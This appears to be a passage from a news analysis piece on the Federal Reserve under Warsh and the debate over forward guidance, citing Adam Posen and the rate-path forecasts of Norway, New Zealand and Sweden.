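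Warsh says the only true test of the Fed's credibility is whether it delivers stable prices and high employment. Those results matter most, but they arrive years after the decisions and depend partly on luck. Adam Posen, who heads the Peterson Institute for International Economics, says in *Warsh’s hawkish turn meets its skeptics* (Mueller, 2026) that deciding at the last minute without transparency is "avoiding accountability for your past mistakes". He adds that outsiders will find it hard to see whether a central bank that does this is learning.

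It is also hard for the Fed to stay silent about its plans. Warsh said in August 2026 that the Fed must be confident that inflation was moving to its target "clearly and at sufficient speed". Investors took the speech as a hint of higher interest rates, and the Fed raised them the next month. Such a standard still guides markets, but nobody can score it because "sufficient speed" is undefined. Nor has the Fed tried this approach in a crisis yet. Economists told The Journal that guidance can be important for calming markets during a sharp downturn.

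Much of the case against forward guidance concerns promises about interest rates, and a central bank can stop making those while still forecasting inflation and unemployment. Even publishing a forecast path for interest rates does not have to stop policymakers from changing course. The central banks of Norway and New Zealand both publish one, and they were among the first in rich countries to raise rates in 2021. Sweden's central bank forecast in February 2022 that it would not raise rates until 2024, then raised them that April. Publishing the forecast did not prevent the change, and it let everyone see how badly wrong the bank had been.
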